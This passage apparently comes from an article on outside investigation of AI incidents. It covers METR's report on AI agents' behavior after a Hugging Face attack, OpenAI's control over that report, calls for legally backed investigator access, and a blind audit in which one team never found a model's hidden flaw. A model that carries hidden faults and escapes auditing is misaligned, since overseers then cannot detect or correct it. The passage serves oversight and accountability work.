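After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. OpenAI had given METR an unusual amount of information, including more than a thousand transcripts, but kept the right to remove anything non-public from the report. METR says that what OpenAI removed without an explicit note wasn't important to the report's conclusions. It also admits that, while drafting, it considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of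 agents’ behavior*, the LessWrong copy of the report, wanted investigators to have full editorial independence and the same sort of access as America's transport accident investigators, required by law if companies refuse. For now, most outside researchers who want to check a "very low" rating can only send the model messages, like the fourth team in Anthropic's blind audit, which never found what was wrong with its model.
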